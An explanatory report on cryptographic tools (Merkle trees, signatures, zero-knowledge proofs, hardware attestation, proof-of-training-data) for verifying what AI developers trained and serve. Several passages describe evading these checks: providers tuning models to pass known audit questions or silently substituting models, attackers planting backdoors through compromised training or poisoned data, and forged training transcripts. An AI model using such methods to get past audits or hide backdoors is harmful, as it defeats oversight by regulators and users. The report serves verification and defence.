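# Cryptographic provenance and verification as tools for AI governance

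## What does it mean to prove what an AI developer did?

Cryptographic provenance and verification let an AI developer give outsiders evidence about what it did, such as which data it used, how much computation it used, or which version of a model answered a given question. Audits, laws and treaties about AI depend on such claims, but usually only the developer has the records needed to check them. Developers have reason to keep these records confidential, since they contain trade secrets and sometimes other people's private data. The right techniques let outsiders check some of these claims without relying on the developer's word or seeing the confidential information.

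A case from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and failed on a second simulated network. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a different point in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Both checkpoints had the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later attributed part of a public dispute about the model to this,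 because Anthropic's partners had the stronger version while some of the published scores came from the earlier one.

The public knows about the two versions because AISI and Epoch AI wrote about them. Someone who had only the name could not have told them apart. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the general problem: an auditor tests a model before release, the developer opens the service to the public, and months later neither the auditor nor a user can establish that the service still runs the tested model. The paper also examines the best label then available, an identifier that OpenAI attached to answers to mark the configuration behind them. Across 69,600 answers from six model names, every name had more than one identifier. The most stable name, a dated version that OpenAI documents as fixed, had 37 in two months. A new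 identifier may only reflect different hardware or serving software, so these changes are not evidence that OpenAI swapped the model, but an auditor also cannot use the identifier to establish whether the service still runs the model that was tested.

An auditor who puts the old test questions to the service again and compares the answers can reach the wrong conclusion. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests of this kind either accuse honest providers who changed only permitted settings, or miss models derived from the claimed one. A provider who recognises the auditor's questions can also tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Better evidence has to come from where the computation happens, so the developer has to help produce it.

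### What there is to check

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model batches of data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this step many times, and the developer saves checkpoints along the way. Inference uses the weights to compute an answer without changing them.

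A claim about training has the form "this procedure, on this data, produced these weights", and a claim about inference has the form "these weights, on this question, produced this answer". The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. Since the verifier often isn't allowed to see the data or the weights, the two parties need a way to fix which data and weights the claim refers to without revealing them.

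The basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash.

A commitment is a short published value that ties a developer to a specific file without revealing it. In their survey of the field, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) name the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches the value. A developer can make a commitment by hashing the file together with a long random number. Without the random number, the commitment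 would not hide a file that someone could guess. For example, anyone who suspected that a dataset consisted of a certain book could hash the book and compare the result with the published value.

A single hash of a whole dataset has a drawback, because the developer would have to open all of it to show that one document belongs. The Merkle tree removes this drawback. Take eight documents, D1 to D8:

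1. The developer hashes each document (with its own random number, if the contents are secret), which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes neighbours together in pairs, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It hashes those in pairs, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes these two together. The result is the Merkle root, and the developer publishes only that.

To show that D6 was in the set, the developer hands over D6, its random number and the three hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The verifier computes h6 from the document and its random number, h56 from h5 and h6, h5678 from h56 and h78, and the root from h1234 and h5678. If the result equals the published root, D6 was in the set, since a document from outside the set would have to produce the same hash. The developer doesn't have to reveal the other seven documents. Even for a million documents, the proof needs only about twenty hashes. *Certificate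 Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) uses such trees for public logs of website certificates, and puts different prefixes before documents and inner nodes to stop anyone from passing off an inner node as a document.

The root fixes the set of documents. Whether the developer trained on that set, or on that set alone, is another matter.

### Signed statements and proofs

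A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which it uses to compute the signature from the message, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot forge a signature on a new one.

Suppose a developer signs the sentence "we trained this model only on the dataset with this Merkle root". The signature establishes that the developer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it would be equally valid if the statement were false. The verifier gains a statement that the developer cannot disown if the truth comes out, but still has no reason to believe it beyond the developer's reputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates developers' self-reported test results as providing very little confidence on their own, and signing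 them would not change that.

Photographs illustrate the difference. Some cameras sign each picture as they take it, but as Balan and colleagues explain, the signature no longer matches once an editor crops the picture. The editing software can sign the cropped version, but then the reader has to trust the software and whoever controls it. Researchers have built an alternative that lets the editor prove that the published picture was cropped from one with a valid camera signature, without revealing the part that was removed, so the reader still has to trust the camera but no longer the editor.

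The technique behind this is the zero-knowledge proof. The provider of an AI service could use one to prove the statement "I know weights that match this public commitment, and they give this answer to your question." Roughly, the prover's software rewrites the computation as a very long system of equations in whole numbers, commits to the values that solve it, and answers random challenges about them. If the claim is false, the equations do not all hold, and the proof system is designed so that almost any challenge exposes the failure. This property, called soundness, means that a false claim passes only with negligible probability. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with a feasible amount of computing power, but that limitation hardly matters for governance.

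Two limits matter more. The equations normally reveal the model's architecture (how many layers it has and of what kind), though the weights stay hidden. And because the proof systems calculate in whole numbers while models use fractions, the proof usually concerns a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. The verifier needs some reason to think the copy faithfully represents the original.

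### Four kinds of evidence and whom they oblige one to trust

Signed records and zero-knowledge proofs are two of the four kinds of evidence. Recomputation, the simpler of the other two, means running all or part of the computation again and comparing the results. Whoever does this needs the weights and the data, so the developer must either give the verifier access to them or agree with the verifier on a third party.

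In attestation, the chip does the signing instead of the company. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a scheme in which the processor hashes the code, weights and settings at start-up, inside a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot ordinarily read or change). It uses a built-in key to sign the hash together with a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. An outside checker compares the hash with a list of approved values that the operator has already published.

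| Evidence | What the verifier receives | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A statement with a signature | The signer's honesty, and its care with the private key |
| Recomputation | The result of a second run | Whoever performs the second run, and the machines they use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A file that software can check | The mathematics, the proof software, and the match between integer copy and model |
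| Attestation | A report with a chip's signature | The chip's designer and maker, their handling of keys, and the physical protection of the machine |

Methods that require less trust generally take more compute. A signature takes almost none, while recomputation can take as much as the original run. Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in any person or company, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of researchers in this field, reports that generating them has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference, though the gap has been narrowing for two years. Attestation takes much less compute, but according to the same summary it offers only limited protection against skilled physical attacks, which is a problem when the developer being checked owns the data center.

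Attestation looks like the nearest remedy for the problem of proving that the model a developer serves is the one that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes hashing the model inside trusted execution environments at evaluation and at deployment, then comparing the hashes. In 2025 it estimated that this was one to four years away. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

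None of the four covers a computation that the prover doesn't disclose. They also tend to cover one stage at a time. Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six stages (checking the raw data, preparing it, training, evaluation, inference, and the later removal of data from a trained model), and in 2025 they knew of no system that verified the whole chain. The links between stages are the weak points. Unless a proof of training and a proof of inference refer to the same commitment, the user has no assurance that the model that gave the answer is the one that came out of the honest training run. At least one research system, ZKAudit, links the two. The gap between the raw data and the training set is wider, because developers filter and convert the data in many ways for which hardly anyone has built proofs.

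### Checking a sample

Where it costs too much to check everything, the verifier can check items at random. Let f be the fraction of items that are false. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a provider answers 1% of requests with a cheaper model than the one it sells, and the verifier checks 300 requests. The probability that the verifier misses every substitution is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so it catches the provider about 95% of the time. The total number of requests hardly matters, which makes the method attractive for large services. If the provider cheats on a fraction f of requests, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks, so a fraud rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

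Sampling is unlikely to catch rare fraud. If one item in a million is false, 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding a false one. Sampling is therefore nearly useless against someone who needs to cheat only once, though it works against a provider who cheats habitually to save money.

The prover must also commit to all the items before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, or it could repair exactly those. A Merkle root can serve as the commitment. More elaborate protocols let the verifier check more with the same effort. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a scheme for checking claims about a model's average performance in which the auditor's work grows only with the square root of the owner's. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor would run a hundred evaluations if the owner ran ten thousand.

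### Why two honest runs can disagree

The sampling rule assumes that a check reliably distinguishes true items from false ones. A second run on graphics chips (GPUs), the processors on which most AI models run, is not fully reliable, because computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every operation. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. In that order, the sum is about 0.2002, the nearest BF16 value to 0.2. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives an intermediate sum that rounds to about 0.3008 and a final result of about 0.2012.

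A GPU splits long sums into blocks and adds the blocks together. The split depends on the chip, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes differences between generations. It also depends on how many requests the chip processes together, which varies on a busy service. The company Thinking Machines, in work that Willison (2025) quotes, names this varying load as the main reason the same question gets different answers.

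The differences are tiny, but they can grow. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding error can determine which one it picks. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, and the texts diverged from that point. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always picking the most likely token. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation vanished on that test when the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Training is even more sensitive. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

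A verifier who compares hashes would reject such honest runs, since even the smallest difference in the results produces a different hash. One solution is to fix the order of addition. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that on identical hardware, the software and the shape of the input determine that order, except in programs that add partial results as they arrive. The prover would then have to record these conditions, including the type of chip, and the verifier would have to reproduce them. The other solution is to accept results that differ by no more than a set tolerance, but a dishonest prover can then make any change that stays within it.

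## What does a signed record of data and training establish?

A provenance record lists what went into a model and what came out, and its author signs the list. Developers can produce one with freely available software.

A full record contains hashes of each dataset, the training code and the finished weights, along with the settings and the software environment. If the developer started from an existing model, the record also contains that model's hash. The weights from one training run are often the starting point for another, and their hash then appears in both records and links them. Anyone who has all the records can trace a deployed model back to its first dataset.

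In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

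A model usually consists of many files, so the signing program hashes each file, writes the hashes into one list and signs the list. The verifier checks the signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the list. Attackers can steal a long-lived private key, so many projects now use Sigstore, a signing service that issues short-lived certificates to people who log in with an existing account. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore also records the identity and the signature in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly remove entries from. A developer therefore cannot backdate a statement or later deny having made it.

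*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". The recipient first decides whether to trust A, and trusts A less in future if A turns out to have lied.

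### One record from start to finish

In *AIBoMGen* (2026), Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues present a training platform that writes the record itself, so that nobody has to rely on the model's creator to fill it in. A job goes through these steps:

1. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and the training settings through the platform's interface.
2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files and trains the model inside an isolated container.
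3. The worker notes the settings and the software environment, and hashes the inputs and outputs.
4. It writes the hashes into a link file, in a format called in-toto that records what went into a step and what came out, and signs the file.
5. It produces a readable inventory that refers to the link file, signs that too, and uploads everything to storage.
6. A verifier submits the inventory to the platform, which checks both signatures. The verifier can also submit a single file, such as the dataset, to find out whether its hash matches the recorded one.

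The record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds to produce, however long training lasted. This added about 3% to a 13-second job and less than 0.2% to a 231-second one. These were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card, and the timing test varied only the number of passes over the data. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so the figures don't apply directly to a training set of many terabytes, although training on it would also take far more work.

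The larger drawback is that users cannot run their own code on the platform, since anyone who could might falsify the record. They can only choose among approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression on tables and images. Companies that build the most advanced models write their own training code and run it on machines they control. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs. Without a neutral operator like that, the party under examination would be signing its own record.

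Even a neutral operator would miss many problems. AIBoMGen checks that a dataset has the right structure, but it still issues a valid record for a well-formed dataset that someone has poisoned to corrupt the model.

### Who signs, and who checks

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised a common format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

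Checking signatures is less advanced. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators who download NVIDIA's models to run them still have to verify the signatures by hand. The OpenSSF signature format covers only a list of files and their hashes, and Maruseac and colleagues describe information about training data as a later addition. A valid signature on an NVIDIA model therefore establishes that the files came from NVIDIA unaltered, which protects users against a tampered download but tells them nothing about the training data.

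The AI bill of materials is a format for the inventory of inputs. It extends the software bill of materials, and the two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI. These standards are still changing. For example, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) cites a proposal to add fields to SPDX for the history of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such inventories, including a hash of the model, a description of its parent models and the author's signature. The group states that none of this is mandatory.

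Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much information is available for these inventories. They took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and used a program to build an inventory from each model's page. Every inventory had the required fields, but these cover little more than the format's basic structure and the model's identity. The information that makes an AI inventory useful, such as limitations and safety risks, was often sparse or missing. Signing such an inventory would make it harder to alter but would not add the missing information.

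### Proving that a document is in the data, or that it is not

If a developer publishes a detailed record, signs it and enters it in a log, an outsider can confirm that the files are exactly the ones the signer vouched for, and that the signer did so no later than the date of the log entry. If several records link to one another, the outsider also knows the order in which the signer claims the steps took place. The outsider still does not know whether the developer listed all its datasets, had the right to use them, or trained on them at all.

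It is easier to prove that a document is in the listed data than to prove that it is absent. A Merkle proof, a path of a few hashes up to the root, shows that a document is present. An absent document has no such path, so this kind of proof can't assure a newspaper that its article is not in the data.

The developer can solve this by sorting the fingerprints before building the Merkle tree. Suppose it has eight documents with these fingerprints (in reality long hashes, here two digits): 07, 19, 23, 48, 56, 71, 88, 94. It builds the tree on this list and publishes the root. The newspaper's article has the fingerprint 60. The developer gives the verifier the fingerprints 56 and 71, their positions (five and six), and the hashes h78 and h1234. The verifier hashes the two fingerprints and combines the results into h56, the hash for positions five and six. It then combines h56 with h78 to get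 h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result matches the published root, 56 and 71 are next to each other in the list, and because the list is sorted, 60 is not in it.

The proof fails if the list isn't sorted, because a developer who had hidden 60 in position one could still present the same two neighbours. Someone therefore has to check the order of the whole list. An auditor could do this by looking at all the fingerprints, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof that they are in ascending order. Another design avoids this check by using an enormous, mostly empty tree in which each fingerprint determines its place, so the developer only has to show that the article's place is empty.

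Absence proofs also make it harder to keep the data confidential. If the developer mixes a secret random number into each fingerprint, the newspaper cannot compute the fingerprint of its own article. Without the random numbers, outsiders can again guess a document's contents and check the guess against the fingerprints. Cryptographers can avoid both problems with fingerprints that need a secret key to compute but that others can verify, though this makes the scheme more complicated.

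A more serious weakness is that a fingerprint identifies exact bytes, so an article with one added space counts as a different document. A developer could truthfully prove that the newspaper's own file is absent while training on a copy from another website. Somebody would have to search the documents themselves for similar passages to rule this out.

These proofs cover only the list that the developer committed to. A proof that a newspaper's article isn't on the list is of little use to the newspaper without a guarantee that the developer trained on nothing else. A proof that a document is on the list doesn't show that the developer used it. To test whether a training run used the declared data, a verifier needs a training transcript as well as the signed list. The transcript includes the data order and the checkpoints saved during training.

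### Why nobody can rebuild the model and compare

Outsiders can check that ordinary software was built from its published source code by compiling the code again and comparing hashes, a practice called reproducible builds. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which more than 96% of the packages in a release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, were identical in every byte when rebuilt.

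Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this defence fails for trained models because two untampered runs of the same procedure produce different weights. In their example, an attacker takes over a company's training machines and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. The company's systems sign the record as usual. An outsider who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different hash, but this would have happened without the attack too, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. They conclude that schemes such as in-toto only move trust from the model to whoever attests the process, and an attacker who controls that party can obtain a valid record for a poisoned run.

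This is right about training as companies usually do it, and about comparing final hashes. A verifier with a transcript could still check the run by repeating short stretches of it, which gives rounding errors less time to grow. But a signed record of training still lacks the kind of independent test that keeps software builders honest.

One practical proposal is to split the pipeline. Ordinary hash comparison would verify steps that always give the same output from the same input, such as preparing data or converting files, and only training would depend on attestation.

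### Testing the split on quantization

Liu and Tsai's study of quantization tests this idea, because quantization is one of the steps that Cesarano and Monperrus name as suitable. Quantization stores weights with fewer digits so that a model fits on smaller machines. Someone other than the original developer often does it, so a user may run a file that the developer never signed.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. They found 198 suitable for checking whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to repeat the conversion, and no publisher had. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that the test required. They also searched the accompanying descriptions, but only 19 gave the release of the conversion program and none gave the compiler.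 The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198 collections under a lenient rule, or 111 under a stricter one.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. Using only the information on the model's page, they matched one of the eight. Two details accounted for most of the failures. The first was the publisher's recipe, since a file with a standard 4-bit label could contain parts that the publisher had kept at higher precision. The second was a compiler setting. The program stores weights in blocks with a common scale, and searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some processors round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored weights. Once Liu and Tsai supplied the recipe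 and fixed the setting, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors (the Intel and AMD family) and five on ARM processors. The file that never matched came from an older release of the program, and they could not reproduce it with any of the six configurations they tried.

Calibration was harder to reproduce. Publishers often run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, then use the estimates during quantization. Liu and Tsai repeated this for one model with the same text, and none of the 186 sets of estimates came out identical. The differences were typically only about one part in 18,000, but using the new estimates changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up its weights. The publisher therefore has to supply its own estimates and record their hash.

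The split can work for quantization, but only if publishers record a few details that they currently leave out. The compiler setting barely reduces quality. In the one model tested, prediction error rose by 0.06%, which was within the noise. Yet as of September 2026, the setting was not the program's default. A step that involves no training is not necessarily repeatable.

Data preparation is probably harder to reproduce, and it matters more for claims about datasets. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how web sources change without notice and how human annotators label examples. A verifier can repeat the filtering of a saved crawl, but can't repeat the crawl itself or the annotators' judgements. Rebuilding a file also doesn't protect against bad inputs. If someone prepares the original weights so that the model becomes harmful only after quantization, an honest rebuild reproduces the harmful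 file exactly.

### What the law asks for

Laws on training data require much less than a signed record. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, whether the provider used licensed data, user data or AI-generated data, and the domains that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10%. A newspaper might find its website on that list but could not use the list to check whether a particular article was included.

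California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. Among other things, the summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

Hardly anyone can check these statements. The EU's AI Office monitors whether providers have published a summary, but under recital 108 of the Act it should do this without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The Commission can demand documents, and from August 2026 it can fine providers, so a provider that lies takes a risk, though someone would first have to suspect the lie. AB 2013 creates no inspector and sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement is left to more general laws.

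Neither law requires a commitment to the underlying data. If developers had to publish a Merkle root with each summary, a court that later ordered a developer to hand over its training data could at least check whether the files matched those the developer had committed to.

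## Can a training run be checked from its saved transcript?

Few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run, but a verifier can repeat some of its many small steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea, in which the prover saves checkpoints during training and records which data went into each batch. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If they nearly match, the prover probably did the work between those two checkpoints as recorded.

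Jia and colleagues wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that it had trained the model, and a company that spreads its training over other people's computers to be able to check the work done on them. In both cases the cheater wants to avoid the computation that training requires, so the method only has to make forging a record take at least as much computation as an honest run. Other researchers later forged proofs that passed the early versions of the method.

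A developer that hides forbidden training data from a regulator has already paid for the training run and may be willing to spend more to conceal what it did. A check meant for regulators therefore has to work even against a developer whose budget exceeds the cost of the run.

### What a proof of training data has to guarantee

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define such a check and call it proof-of-training-data. Let D\* be the data that the prover really used, M\* the settings needed to repeat the run (the architecture, the random seeds and so on), and W\* the final weights. During training the prover also keeps some evidence, J\*. A valid protocol meets two conditions:

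- If the prover honestly hands over D\*, M\* and J\*, the verifier accepts them with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the prover claims a different dataset D, with any settings and evidence that it can feasibly compute, the verifier rejects the claim with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The conditions are probabilistic because hardware noise affects the run and the verifier randomly chooses what to check.

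In practice the evidence is the series of checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, W\*. These checkpoints, the data and the settings make up the training transcript. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The transcript needs two properties, uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the prover can't find a second dataset for which honest training would also end in W\*. Without further rules, the prover could find one by declaring that training had started from W\*. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced.

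A verifier could test whether a transcript is faithful by repeating the whole training run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every developer would need as much compute as all the developers combined. They instead accept a check that needs less compute but will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents.

### Fixing the seed and the data order

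To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take the choice of starting weights and data order away from the prover. The prover hashes each document d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes to a random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ joins two strings. Publicly known random number generators then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. A verifier who has the hashes of the documents can recompute both. The prover picks r freely, which lets it run several experiments on the same data.

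Suppose the prover trains on a forbidden dataset and later wants to present a harmless one. Changing even one letter of one document changes the seed, so the harmless dataset would produce starting weights and a document order that don't match the saved checkpoints. The rule also prevents the prover from designing documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a certain point in training, since it can't know what the weights will be when the model reaches those documents.

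The argument has a gap, because a prover might try many values of r until one leads to the desired final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an infeasible number of attempts, since training a large network can produce very many different sets of weights. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails for the simplest models, where training reaches nearly the same weights from any starting point, and they leave open exactly when it holds.

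### Retraining a segment

The most reliable test of faithfulness is to retrain. The verifier starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data of segment i and obtains its own version of the next checkpoint, Ŵᵢ. It then computes the reproduction error:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the distance between the two runs' final weights by the average distance that the runs moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05.

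Because different machines round numbers differently, an honest segment rarely has an error of exactly zero. It passes if the error stays below a tolerance ε with high probability. Setting ε too low would lead to false accusations.

### Looking for traces of the data

Retraining costs as much as the original work on the segment, so the verifier can only do it for a few. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test that it can run on all of them. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then gradually fades. They measure it with a memorization score, based on the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text:

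M(d, W) = (mean loss on validation documents) − (loss on document d)

The validation documents come from the same dataset, but the prover holds them out of training. If the model has a mean loss of 3.2 on them and a loss of 3.0 on d, the score for d is 0.2. The verifier samples documents from a segment and computes their scores at the checkpoints before and after it. Real training makes the scores jump between the two checkpoints, but they normally don't jump if the prover invented the later one.

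A refinement of the test estimates how many documents the prover may have skipped. The verifier measures how much each validation document's score changed over the segment and finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10% of these changes lie. Documents that the model trained on should rarely fall below the cutoff, whereas about 10% of skipped documents should, because their scores change like those of validation documents. If 4% of the segment's documents fall below the cutoff, the prover can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment's documents. Because this is an upper limit, a high value is a reason to retrain the segment, not proof of cheating.

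### The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because the research group EleutherAI had published the models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

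On average, the score for a segment peaked at the checkpoint directly after it. The pattern was clearer in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest, and it persisted when GPT-2 was trained on the same data twice. It weakened towards the end of training, when the weights change less at each step.

They then used GPT-2 to test ways a dishonest prover might cheat. When they joined the transcripts of two different runs, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier segments. Artificial checkpoints could disguise the jump but failed the memorization test, even when it used only 1% of the data. The test also consistently distinguished honest segments from those in which they had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the documents, again with a 1% sample.

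Added data was harder to find. The verifier can't compute memorization scores for documents it doesn't know about, and the test showed nothing unusual when Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment by 50% with more web text or by 5% with code from GitHub. But the weights changed more in that segment than in its neighbours, which would lead a verifier to retrain it, and retraining exposed the addition.

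The memorization tests use as little as 1.3% of the training run's compute, not counting retraining. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%).

### How many segments to retrain

The sampling rule gives an idea of the extra cost. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments, the prover has falsified 5% of them, and the verifier retrains 60 at random. It misses all the false ones with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so it catches the prover about 95% of the time. The rule treats the draws as independent, but a verifier wouldn't retrain the same segment twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the exact formula for N segments of which k are false and s are checked:

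P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from N. For the example, the formula gives 95.8%. The verifier uses 6% of the original run's compute.

The same 60 checks have only a 6% chance of finding a single false segment, and the prover may need only one. Xia and colleagues point out that a corrupted state carries forward even if the prover computes every later step correctly. Every segment after the false one would then pass, but the tampering would still affect the final model.

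The main weakness of this approach is that its tests miss small additions of data. Choi and colleagues say the tests therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, and describe them as heuristics without a proof of security. The tests also miss small direct changes to the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor. The method is better suited to questions about large amounts of data, such as whether a developer trained on far more text than it declared.

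The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts don't exist before training, so nobody can fix their order in advance. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest checking the transcript on an isolated cluster that both parties trust, an idea from Shavit's framework for monitoring AI chips.

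### Removing the hardware noise

If two honest runs gave identical weights, the verifier could compare hashes and would not have to allow for small differences, which a dishonest prover could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) produced identical weights on different types of GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their prover calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

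Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two permitted numbers. For example, in decimal, suppose both parties round to two places, and one chip computes 0.12499 while the other computes 0.12501. One party gets 0.12 and the other gets 0.13, and their models diverge from there. The prover therefore logs which way it rounded values near the midpoint, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

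The scheme is "optimistic" because nobody checks a run until the client who ordered it becomes suspicious. A verifier then repeats the entire run with the help of the log. The trainer and the verifier each build a Merkle tree over the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare the two hashes below, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat this at each level. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first one on which they disagree in ten rounds. A judge with little compute can then determine who is right by repeating only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

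Srivastava and colleagues tested an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Every pairing of prover and verifier produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

For GPT-2, the log took up 18 to 22 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, though the verifier needed only about twenty of the log's entries to correct its rounding. The log grows with the amount of text, so at the same rate, a step with several million tokens, as in the training of larger language models, would need well over 100 gigabytes.

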